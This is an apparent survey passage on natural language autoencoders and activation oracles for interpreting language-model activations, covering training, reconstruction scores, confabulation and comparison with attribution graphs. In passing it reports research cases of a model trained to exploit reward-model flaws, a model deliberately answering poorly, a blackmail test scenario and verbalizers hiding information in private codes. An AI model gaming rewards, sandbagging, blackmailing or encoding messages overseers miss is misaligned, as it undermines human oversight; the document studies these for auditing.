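The verbalizer can't learn this way, because its output is made of separate tokens, which can't change by tiny amounts. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with the negative squared distance as its reward. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several texts that the verbalizer writes for the same activation. Suppose four texts lead to errors of 0.12, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.20. The average is 0.16, so the update makes the first two texts more likely and the last two less likely.

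The reward applies to a text as a whole. If the text with an error of 0.12 contains four apt snippets and one invented quotation, the update makes the quotation more likely along with the rest. Over many activations, invented quotations become more or less common depending on their average effect on the reconstruction. Chalnev suggests assigning credit to individual tokens instead, which is possible in principle because the reconstructor is differentiable.

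The loss also doesn't require the text to rule out false accounts of the activation. Denamganaï (2026, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*) points out that training compares each reconstruction with one target activation and never with a set of alternatives. A text can therefore score well even if it fits a similar but false account equally well.

To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty grows as the verbalizer's next-word probabilities move away from those it had just after the warm start. In early experiments without the warm start, the text in some runs became garbled while FVE kept rising.

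Readability also depends on whether the reward uses a logarithm. The researchers still apply one, which they added because a few activations in Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, were extremely long and produced huge errors. They now rescale every activation to length one, so the logarithm is no longer needed for that. In informal tests, removing it slowed training but noticeably improved writing and coherence at the same FVE.

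The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes more steps than the one before. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or about 576 processor-hours, not counting the warm start. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B in 90 processor-hours on the newer H200. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Reading every position is therefore impractical in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, and someone has to choose which positions to read.

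### What an FVE of 0.7 leaves out

FVE compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, written h̄:

```
FVE  =  1  −  loss / ( average over activations h of  ‖ h − h̄ ‖² )
```

At an FVE of 0.7, the reconstruction from the text accounts for 70% of the variation between activations. That percentage measures squared distance, so it doesn't mean that 70% of the sentences are true or that the text covers 70% of the concepts present.

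The missing part can matter more than its share of the variance suggests. Suppose a single direction represents that the model is probably being tested, and this direction accounts for 1% of the variance. Omitting this from the text lowers the FVE by only about 0.01, even if the direction determines what the model does next.

Rescaling to length one also discards the activation's original length, so the score depends only on its direction. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) therefore expresses the reward as a function of the cosine similarity between the original and the reconstruction. When both vectors have length one, the squared distance between them is 2 × (1 − cosine similarity).

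This relation helps in reading published scores, because a cosine similarity can look much better than the matching FVE. Chalnev reports a cosine of about 0.8, which is a squared distance of 0.4. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5, the FVE would be only 0.2, and an FVE of 0.7 would need a cosine of about 0.93. The 0.5 is an invented figure, but activations often do point in similar directions, which lowers the error of guessing the average.

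FVE also depends on the text used to measure it. The model card for one public verbalizer, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, gives an FVE of 0.752 on the verbalizer's own training mix of chat and web text. FVE could be lower on unusual prompts. A higher FVE also doesn't guarantee a more informative verbalization. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it scored best on four of the five tests of whether the verbalizations revealed known facts. This comparison is loose because the target models differ.

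Chalnev's system is a clearer example of how much a description can omit. The reconstructor could pick out the right activation from a pool of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, using only the description. But when GPT-5 read the descriptions and answered a yes-or-no question about the language of the original text, it was right 50.7% of the time, no better than guessing. A linear probe on the same activations scored 99.5%, so the activations did contain this information. Chalnev suspected that the descriptions omitted it because the system was trained only on English text, and adding other languages raised GPT-5's score to 78.5%.

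### One text for the whole vector

With an SAE or a CLT, anyone can check why a feature is active, because its activation comes from a dot product between its encoder vector and the residual stream. A verbalizer instead passes the whole activation vector through all the layers of a language model and produces a single text. This text is holistic, meaning that it describes the activation as a whole without recording which part of the vector produced which sentence. The couplet's verbalization, for example, doesn't show which directions led to the remark about amateur writing and which led to the mentions of "rabbit".

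The verbalizer can therefore add information that isn't in the activation. If an activation contains only "Dallas" and "capital of the state", the verbalizer may write "Texas" because it is itself a language model with some knowledge of geography. Chalnev raises the same worry about arithmetic, where a verbalizer that recognizes the problem could solve it while writing the description. In Chalnev's tests, the verbalizer mostly failed to report information that was in the activation. For multiplications with two-digit answers, the description contained the correct first digit 52% of the time, while a probe could read it from the activation every time.

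There is some evidence that the text changes systematically with the vector. Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined activations as in the classic analogy king − man + woman ≈ queen, and gave the resulting vectors to the public NLAs for four models. When they took the activations at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the texts contained the fourth word ("queen" in the example) and almost none contained the subtracted word. In cases where the third word's activation alone never produced the fourth word, the combined vector still did so in 77% to 82% of texts, so the verbalizer wasn't simply associating from "woman" to "queen". Subtracting a meaning from the vector seems to remove it from the text. These results describe the verbalizer's behavior across many vectors, but they don't identify the source of any one sentence in an ordinary verbalization.

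### Leading questions

An investigator can ask an oracle about the exact point in doubt, whereas an NLA's text may never mention it. But the oracle can use the question to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an early Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. NLA texts described the user as Russian long before the reply, although no question had suggested this. If the researchers had asked an oracle whether the model represented the user as Russian, a yes could have been a plausible guess based on the question.

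They also trained their own oracles, which were sensitive to wording. For a model that deliberately gave poor answers, they could ask "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or ask whether it had answered that way out of ethical concern. Simple rewordings like this shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also invented confident explanations, which the researchers found harder to sort out than an NLA's inventions because the question had supplied a theme. They trained the oracles with a minimal recipe and one narrow set of questions, so better oracles may be less sensitive to wording. Still, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of the question for each secret-keeping test and reported results for the one that did better on separate validation prompts, so their published accuracies are for a well-chosen question.

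An oracle can also answer correctly without revealing anything about the model's internal state beyond its input. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes one form of this problem, called text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the words near the activation and paraphrases them. Zhao and colleagues add that when an answer is wrong, it is unclear whether the oracle misread the activation or read it correctly and answered badly. In their alternative, one model reconstructs the source text from the activation without seeing a question, and a second model answers using only that text. The best version scored 0.61 on the Llama activations when the Llama model did its own decoding, compared with 0.49 for the best method that takes a question. Readers can inspect the intermediate text, but the training rewards recovering the original passage rather than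 describing how the model interpreted it.

When a verbalization is used to check a graph, the choice of question strongly affects how much the answer adds. If the graph has a "Texas" supernode and the investigator asks an oracle, "Is the model thinking about Texas?", a yes adds little because the question already mentions Texas. "Which place is this about?" is less leading. An NLA's fixed prompt contains no hint about the particular case, although the warm start still biases the text towards certain kinds of content.

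### Content at one point

NLA training rewards a text for capturing what one activation contains, at one layer and one token position. The activation may carry information from anywhere earlier in the prompt, but what it contains can change with the layer's depth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Verbalizations from an NLA reading a layer just before the midpoint mentioned reward models. Those from NLAs reading a layer two-thirds of the way up did not, though they often mentioned the specific flaws.

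The choice of token position matters just as much. In a test that gave Claude Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Verbalizations of the tokens right next to those words did not mention the suspicion. So when a verbalization at one position doesn't mention a suspicion, that is poor evidence that the model never had it.

Suppose a verbalizer reads the activation at "is" in the Dallas prompt and writes that the prompt asks for the capital of Texas, with "Austin" likely to follow. If this description is accurate, "Texas" and "Austin" are both present at that layer and position. The model may have used Texas to get from Dallas to Austin, or it may have recalled Austin directly from Dallas, with "Texas" present but not affecting the answer. The description would fit both cases, and training doesn't reward the verbalizer for distinguishing them.

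A verbalization can still read like an account of causes, because the warm-start summaries describe what the preceding text "requires" next. The training doesn't check such statements against the model's computation. Reading the verbalizations for many positions in turn doesn't establish causes either. If "Texas" appears in the verbalization for one token and "Austin" in the verbalization for the next, the investigator learns the order in which the two became readable at that layer, but would still need an intervention to find out whether one led to the other.

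## How far a verbalization can be trusted on its own

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* distinguishes between identifying an activation and characterizing it. In its example, a verbalizer writes that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, because it helps the reconstructor find the right region of activation space, while the second characterizes it by describing what it does. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If someone replaced the second with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction score would change only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector. A good reconstruction is therefore evidence that a text picks out the right activation, but it doesn't test whether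 the text describes that activation correctly.

### Picking out an activation

A reconstructor can recover most of the variance in activations from a quotation of the original text, without any interpretation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the original text. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read activations from 12 positions together.

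Denamganaï proves a more general version of the objection. Take a trained NLA and a fixed rule σ that swaps every possible text for another one, so that "the user is angry" might become "the user is Norwegian". The verbalizer applies the rule to everything it writes, and the reconstructor undoes it before reading. With V for the verbalizer and R for the reconstructor:

```
R( σ⁻¹( σ( V(h) ) ) )  =  R( V(h) )
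```

The reconstructions and the FVE are unchanged, but anyone who reads the new texts as ordinary English will be misled. No reconstruction score can therefore guarantee that a text means what it appears to mean. The proof shows that such a case is possible, but the warm start and the KL penalty pull real verbalizers towards normal English, and Denamganaï allows that reconstruction and readability may go together in NLAs trained in practice.

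Chalnev's system gave an early sign that a description can identify an activation without conveying basic information about the text. Its descriptions could nearly always be used to pick the right activation out of 1,000, but they didn't make clear what language the original text was in. However, the test was easy because the activations were unrelated, so the topic alone would often be enough to find the right one. Leaving out the language is also a less serious fault than stating it incorrectly.

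Denamganaï used alternatives that were harder to rule out. For about 95 real chatbot conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect of the conversation and eight rivals that each changed one or two details. Another model, acting as judge, read the NLA's text and tried to pick out the true account. A judge can sometimes do this without evidence, so Denamganaï measured how much better it did with text from the right conversation than with text from the wrong one, as a share of the possible improvement. For example, a judge that ranks the true account above 60% of the rivals with the wrong text and above 65% with the right text has gained 5 of the 40 available points, or 12.5%.

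The actual result is close to that. The judge gained 12% with the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% with the one for Gemma-3-12B, but 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. Methods using Qwen's NLA gained 58% to 74% when the wrong accounts came from other conversations, so that the task was only to identify which conversation the activation belonged to. The judge also gained only 19% from the answers of an activation oracle, so the weakness isn't limited to NLAs.

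Readers can learn what a conversation said without an NLA, so Denamganaï also tested whether NLA texts reveal a fact about the model's processing. The fact was whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which Denamganaï determined by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but the NLA texts never mentioned the hint, and judges recovered little of the information from them.

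### What training improves

The best reply to the objection comes from five tests in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could tell in advance what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that the context implied. For all three Claude models they studied, scores rose during training, although the training rewarded only reconstruction. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA. A model that read the whole prompt would probably do well on all five, so the tests are more useful for comparing stages of training than for showing that an NLA reveals something hidden.

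In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked whether the improvement goes beyond the general topic. They used pairs of similar texts that give opposite answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Early in training, the probability a judge gave the right answer was typically about two to three times as high after reading the matching verbalization as after reading the other one. Within a few hundred updates, it was about three to eleven times as high. This is more encouraging than the results of Denamganaï's lineups, but the tasks differ. This judge answered a specific question with two options, while Denamganaï's had to notice a changed detail anywhere in an account of a conversation.

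Verbalizations can also contain things that the model fails to report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 prompt wordings they tried, Qwen did better when it read verbalizations of its own activations than when it read the document. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone, so a capable reader could infer this information from the text. The verbalizer may therefore have done some of the inferring.

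In a demonstration from Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated investigator the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. The investigator could find the root of the behaviour without seeing any of the training data when it used an NLA, but not when it used SAEs. The NLA's own training text didn't mention the flaws either. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of them. The verbalizer's text led to a true conclusion about the model, though it may have come partly from that knowledge instead of the activation being described.

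Training a verbalizer for longer doesn't always make its verbalizations more informative. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs for 500 steps each. Every score improved in the first 100 steps. After that, the verbalizations kept getting better at revealing a word that a model had learned to hide, but they got worse at indicating a book's historical period and at mentioning a plausible method for a mathematics problem. Reconstruction improved throughout. They suggest that the verbalizer was replacing information useful to an auditor with information more useful for reconstruction.

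Results on their test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stayed flat after step 100. One explanation they offer is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. But Denamganaï's probe suggests that the activations did contain the information and the text left it out, at least for the models and position in that experiment.

### How often the claims are false

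To study confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 list the checkable claims in each verbalization and check them against the text. The text supported claims about themes more often than claims about names, quotations or other specifics. Most false claims were related to the text. For example, when given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentions.

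They also verbalized the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which recurred across positions were more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers use this as a rule of thumb. Recurrence is weaker evidence than ten independent verbalizations would be, because neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbalizer describes them all, so a systematic error can recur too.

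Lek and colleagues measured the accuracy of verbalizations from the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models. A judge split each verbalization into separate claims and marked each as supported by the source, contradicted by it, or unsupported.

| Model under study | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text they occupy | Accuracy of a judge answering questions about the source from the verbalization |
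| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

A verbalization can be mostly false and still informative. For example, one source passage says that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell and that Jonn Hart is a stage name. The Qwen verbalization correctly conveys that the passage is giving someone's real name, but it gives the wrong names (Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell). The percentages may also make the verbalizations look somewhat less accurate than they are, because the judge compared claims only with the source and could have counted a true statement about what the model was computing as unsupported.

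The evidence is mixed on whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat during training for the Claude models. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, false and unsupported content increased by up to 11 percentage points, and an index of defects rose with FVE (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). Half of that index measures bad writing rather than false claims, so the correlations overstate the evidence that confabulation itself gets worse.

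Part of the trouble may be that the reward overlooks some true statements. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation that is equally likely to point in any of four directions, here called north, south, east and west. A text truthfully narrows this down to "east or west". If all vectors have length one, the reconstructor's smallest possible average error is

```
2  −  2 · ‖ μ ‖
```

where μ is the average of the directions still possible. East and west average to zero, and so do all four directions together. The error is 2 in both cases, and the true statement earns nothing. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text, and rewards texts that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy could equally be north or east, "east or west" now settles the matter. For Gemma-3-12B, this cut unsupported or contradicted claims from 77.8% to 60.8%,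 and for Qwen2.5-7B from 83.7% to 71.9%, with almost no change in how well judges could answer questions about the source. Most claims remained unsupported.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by adding a reward from a judge that checked each text against the source and several likely continuations. When they applied the reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague, for example writing "academic event or presentation announcement" instead of naming a Korean club at a particular university. Applying it only for a final 50 steps made claims substantially more accurate with little of this vagueness. But they instructed the judge to neither reward nor penalize claims it could not check, including those about the model's inner state. The more accurate NLA was therefore not directly trained to describe the model's reasoning correctly.

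*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recommends publishing the error rate on checkable claims and treating it as the minimum error rate for claims that can't be checked. The two rates need not be related, but it is hard to see why a verbalizer that produces false names would be more accurate about motives. Under this rule, very few claims from the released NLAs could be trusted without outside support.

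### Using the reconstructor as a check

If the reconstructor depends on what the text says about an activation, removing a true claim should hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that, on average, it did. Removing a false claim related to the source also hurt the reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers regard the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim.

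*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* reads the same result as support for its objection. A false claim that is nearly right helps because its wording lies near the right region, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to similarity. If the score tracked truth, all false claims should be equally useless. The test also deleted only claims about the input text, so it did not cover claims about the model's thinking.

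A stricter test replaces a claim with a false alternative instead of deleting it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) did this for 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Activations were reconstructed well from the verbalizations, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet only about 2% of the replacements lowered the score by more than 0.05. Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound, because a control recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even if the true share is several times higher, most changes of detail would have little effect on the score. The score depended on the gist of the verbalizations, since it held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words.

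Probes on the same activations also recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than the gist. Dingeto concludes that many of the details are missing from the activation, at least in a form the probes and verbalizer can use, and that the verbalizer fills them in. But the model's next-word predictions still reflected such details, so "missing" may be too strong.

### Private codes

A verbalizer could also encode information in its wording that the reconstructor can use but a person would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing verbalizations, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and found little evidence of it. FVE fell only slightly after each change, and the drop didn't grow over training. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered FVE more, but those changes also remove information.

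These tests can detect a code in the phrasing or the order of points, but they are less suited to detecting one that uses false statements. If "a red mirror" stands for something unrelated to mirrors, a faithful paraphrase or a French translation will still mention a red mirror, and the reconstructor can still decode it.

Dingeto found codes of this second kind in small artificial settings. Each text was a story or a marketplace scene made by filling the slots of a template, so the true contents were known. The verbalizer confidently named a value for every slot, even for slots after the position it was reading, whose values the activation could not contain. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not been trained on this verbalizer's output, the share of coded-slot wording that affected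 the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

Denamganaï tried a similar swap on the released NLAs. On Qwen's texts, a reconstructor from the Gemma NLA ranked accounts of the conversation no worse than Qwen's own. But Gemma's own reconstructor worked better on Gemma's texts than an outside one did, which suggests that the Gemma NLA uses some private convention. Both NLAs were poor at separating true accounts from close rivals, so private conventions can't be the main reason for that failure.

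Dingeto proposes training the model under study so that a simple probe can always read certain chosen facts from its activations. In the artificial settings, this training made the codes disappear. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, a new verbalizer's statements about the chosen words were true 44% of the time, compared with 6% without the extra training. A probe was still more reliable. The method works only on facts someone chose in advance, and it can't help with a model whose training is finished.

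### What the warm start leaves behind

If reconstruction doesn't determine what a text means, the most likely source of its meaning is the set of summaries used in the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt for these summaries "deliberately leads the witness". They used mainly web-like text, partly because it has no assistant character whose thoughts Claude might make up. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings persists through the later training.

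Denamganaï cites an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner that shows how much the starting texts can matter. They trained one NLA in the usual way and another from a warm start designed to produce implausible claims. The two reached nearly the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68, but judges found 7.6% of the claims plausible in the usual NLA and 0.7% in the other. Training for reconstruction had largely succeeded without correcting the bad start. Lek and colleagues report from the same study that claims became less plausible during training even with the usual start.

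Starting a second NLA from summaries that differ from the first one's in more than style would help show which parts of a verbalization come from the activation and which come from the warm start.

### Competition mathematics

Mathematics problems answered without written working are a good test of whether verbalizations reveal reasoning, because the model has to do the working internally. An evaluation published on LessWrong, an online forum, used about 900 problems from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school competitions. Each prompt contained ten examples and five repetitions of the problem, and Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B each had to answer immediately. The released NLA for each model then described the activation at the last token before the answer, and copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded the descriptions.

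Many problems were too hard for the models, so the researchers concentrated on the 123 easiest. Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of these. The verbalizations for Qwen were of little use.

| On the 123 easiest problems | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
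| Text singles that answer out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Text at least hints at reasoning that could lead to the answer | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Text resembles a coherent chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

In one of the best cases, the problem was to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). Gemma's verbalization contained the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with some noise. Verbalizations that explained mistakes were much rarer. Across the full set, only 2 of Gemma's 763 wrong answers had a verbalization that plausibly identified the error.

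The researchers also compared each reconstruction with a constant baseline, the average direction of the activations on these problems. For Qwen, the constant was closer to the true activation than the NLA's reconstruction, so the FVE was below zero. The same NLA scores far higher on its training mix. At a reader's suggestion, one of the researchers corrected for an average bias in the reconstructions, and more than three quarters of them were then closer to the true activation than the constant was. Qwen's NLA did distinguish between problems, but its reconstructions were consistently off in one direction.

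A finer comparison varied the price of a can of soup in a single problem about how many cans a dollar would buy. Here the constant scored better than all three NLAs. Gemma's reconstructions still changed with the price, Llama's changed a little, and Qwen's hardly changed at all. Changing the price altered the activation by less than the error in each reconstruction. A verbalization might still get the price right, but its reconstruction score would be poor evidence that it had.

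The researchers could not rule out that the verbalizer recovers a rough version of the problem and a likely answer, then invents the steps in between. To test how well invented text could reconstruct the activation, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write fake verbalizations from the problem statement alone. A single fake usually reconstructed the activation less well than the real verbalization, but the best of ten matched it. The higher scores for right answers are also consistent with invention, since steps leading to a right answer are easier to make up than steps leading to a wrong one.

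The verbalization that seems to explain a mistake most clearly is open to the same doubt. Asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The verbalization mentioned pseudoprimes and Carmichael numbers, and 561 is the smallest Carmichael number. But Claude Opus could guess this mistake from the problem and the wrong answer, and Gemma also mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of ten fakes.

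An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B gave even more reason for suspicion, because it appears to have solved problems itself rather than reporting how Qwen had tried to solve them. When it could read the activations over a problem's text, it often wrote out a correct solution, and it did so about as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong.

Some evidence suggests that the NLAs weren't purely inventing what they wrote. Their verbalizations usually reproduced the problem poorly, so correct intermediate values are hard to explain unless the activation contained them. However, the verbalizer could have recovered more of the problem than it wrote down. There may also have been little reasoning to find. The NLAs read a layer about two thirds of the way through Gemma, where simple probes predicted the first token of its answer no better than always guessing "1". At the last layer, the probes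 were right about 80% of the time.

The researchers hope that better reconstruction will reveal more detail. Bazzani and Mossing's results make that less certain, because their verbalizations mentioned plausible mathematical methods less often as reconstruction improved. But they studied a different model and counted any plausible method, whether or not the model had used it.

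## Turning a graph and a paragraph into claims that can be compared

To decide whether an attribution graph and a verbalization agree, an analyst has to turn both into claims of the same form. The choices made in this conversion can create or hide agreement, so the analyst should make them before seeing any results.

### Fixing what both describe

Both readings have to concern the same model, prompt, layer and token. The published readings of the carrot couplet don't meet this requirement because they come from different models.

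Even when the graph and the verbalization come from the same model, only the graph's features at the verbalized position, in layers up to the one the verbalizer reads, can be compared with the verbalization. The model had not yet computed the features in later layers when it produced that activation. Features at earlier positions represent content that the model may not have carried forward to the verbalized position.

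The verbalizer's output is also partly random, so the analyst should decide in advance how many texts to sample. If one text in ten mentions Vienna, comparing the graph with that text alone would be misleading.

### Writing the two lists

The analyst writes the graph's claims before reading the verbalization. Many features are active on several kinds of text, and an analyst who has just read about a rabbit is more likely to label an ambiguous feature "rabbit" than "small animals", so the match would come partly from the analyst's labeling.

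Automatic labelling carries a similar risk. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had the language model GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five example texts and the tokens it most promotes or suppresses, then group the features into supernodes. For the grouping, they also gave it the prompt and the three most likely next tokens. This helps it choose a useful level of detail, such as keeping Texas separate while merging the surrounding states. But a sensible label can then come partly from the prompt rather than entirely from the features.

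Next, the analyst splits the verbalization into single claims, which a language model can do. For example, "A geography quiz about Austria, with 'Danube' likely next" contains three claims. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, the write-up of the experiment with an implausible warm start, Claude Opus 4.8 split each verbalization into one or two claims per sentence and scored each from 0 (false) to 1 (true). It skipped any claim whose truth it could not determine. Skipping these claims is sensible when checking against the source text, but it would discard many claims about the internal state of the model being studied, which are the main reason to consult a graph.

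Verbalizations often list several possible next words, so lists need a separate scoring rule. If a verbalization lists five words and the graph supports one, it scores 20% when each word counts as a claim, but 100% when the whole list counts as a single claim that one of the words is likely.

### Four types of claim

Each claim then gets one of four types:

- **Input text:** what the prompt contains, such as "the text mentions the Alps".
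- **Encoded content:** what someone could recover from the activation, such as "Vienna is represented here".
- **Used content:** what affects the output, such as "the representation of Vienna makes 'Danube' more likely".
- **Route:** the steps the model takes, such as "it goes from Austria to Vienna, and from Vienna to the Danube".

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of the field, draws a similar distinction for single features. A feature may predict the sentiment of a text, allow researchers to steer the sentiment of the output, or be part of how the model itself determines sentiment. According to the survey, each claim needs a different test.

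Two claims can agree or conflict only if they are of the same type. Suppose a verbalization mentions the tone of a quiz and the graph shows no effect of tone on the next word. These don't conflict, because the first claim is about what the activations encode and the second is about what the model uses. A claim about use does imply a claim about encoding, but not the reverse. If the model uses content about Vienna at some layer and position, that content must be encoded there, and an analyst can check whether the verbalization mentions it.

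A sentence's type depends on what it claims, even if the method that produced it is a poor source for such claims. For example, "The model works out the capital first" is still a route claim when it appears in a verbalization, so it can match or contradict a graph.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a model completes the prompt "The river that runs through the capital of Austria is the" with "Danube". The graph has three supernodes at the last "the", all in layers the verbalizer can cover, with arrows from "Austria" to "Vienna" and from "Vienna" to "say Danube". The verbalization of the same position mentions Austria, the Alps and the tone of a school quiz. It also gives Salzburg as the capital and "Danube" as the likely next word.

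| Claim | Type | Verbalization | Graph | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The text mentions the Alps | Input text | Asserts | Not needed | False, from the prompt |
| The subject is Austria | Encoded | Asserts | Asserts | Agree |
| "Danube" is a likely next word | Encoded | Asserts | Asserts | Agree |
| The capital in question is Salzburg | Encoded | Asserts | Denies: "Vienna" is active in that role | Conflict |
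| The tone is that of a school quiz | Encoded | Asserts | Silent | No comparison |
| Content about Vienna makes "Danube" more likely | Used | Silent | Asserts | No comparison |
| The model goes from Austria to Vienna to the Danube | Route | Silent | Asserts | No comparison |

"Denies" means that the graph contains something incompatible with the claim, and "silent" means that it contains nothing that supports or contradicts the claim. Of the verbalization's four claims about encoded content, two agree with the graph, one conflicts with it and one has no counterpart in it. It is better to report all three counts than a single percentage, because agreement is 50% if the analyst counts the silent claim as a disagreement and 67% if the analyst drops it.

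A missing node almost always counts as no claim about a concept, rather than as a denial of it. Patel and colleagues tested their labelling on 100 questions about capitals, in which Gemma-2-2B had to work out a state or country on the way to the answer. In 97 cases the labelled graph had a supernode for that intermediate place. In two of the other three, the researchers found the right features by hand. The program had failed to group them, so an analyst who treated the missing supernode as a denial would have been wrong about what the graph contained. Only one graph lacked the features, and it had been pruned, which may have removed them.

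### Broad features and specific claims

Verbalizations tend to be more specific than features. A feature labelled "animals" is compatible with a verbalization about a rabbit, a mouse or a starving wolf. If a judge accepts the feature as support for all three, the graph will seem to confirm almost any claim about animals.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran into this problem when they measured whether SAE features support what NLAs write. They warn that agreement is hard to measure precisely because the NLAs' claims are often more specific than the broad concepts that SAE features capture. They report generally strong agreement and describe the verbalizations as well supported overall, even though many specific claims were inaccurate. Their result is good evidence that NLA texts and SAE features usually concern the same subject, but much weaker evidence for any name or detail in the text.

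This limit is more serious because specific claims about the source text are less often plausible than broad ones. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were plausible 64% of the time for themes, 28% for entities and 24% for details. A broad feature can therefore confirm claims about themes, which need checking least.

One remedy is to weaken each claim until it is no more specific than the feature. An "animals" feature is then evidence that the text concerns an animal, but not evidence for or against a claim about rabbits. Another is to filter out labels too vague to test anything. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to rate labels from 1 to 5 for how clearly and specifically they describe a feature's activity, to be cautious with labels such as "things" or "important words", and to reject features that mix unrelated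 meanings. The survey of SAEs describes a related check for whether one description also fits unrelated features. If "European geography" fits forty features in the dictionary, a match with that label is only weak evidence about Austria.

### Matching and correcting for chance

With more than a few prompts, a language model usually has to do the matching. It gets one claim from the verbalization and the list of claims from the graph, and answers "supports", "denies" or "silent". It shouldn't see the prompt, because it could then accept a claim that fits the prompt even if nothing in the graph supports it.

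People should check a sample of the judge's answers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a grader to detect verbalizations that mention being tested, two of the researchers graded 186 verbalizations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. The hard part was distinguishing texts that refer to a test from texts that only describe a task with a test-like format. Comparing graphs with verbalizations will involve many such borderline cases.

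Even an accurate judge will find some matches by chance, so the analyst also needs to run it with the wrong graph. Suppose that it accepts 80% of the claims against the right graph and 60% of the same claims against a graph from another prompt of the same kind. As with Denamganaï's conversation lineups, the corrected score is a share of the possible improvement:

```
corrected score  =  (right − wrong) / (1 − wrong)
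                 =  (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6)
                 =  0.5
```

A score of 0 means the right graph did no better than the wrong one, and 1 means the judge accepted every claim against the right graph, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the claims are true.

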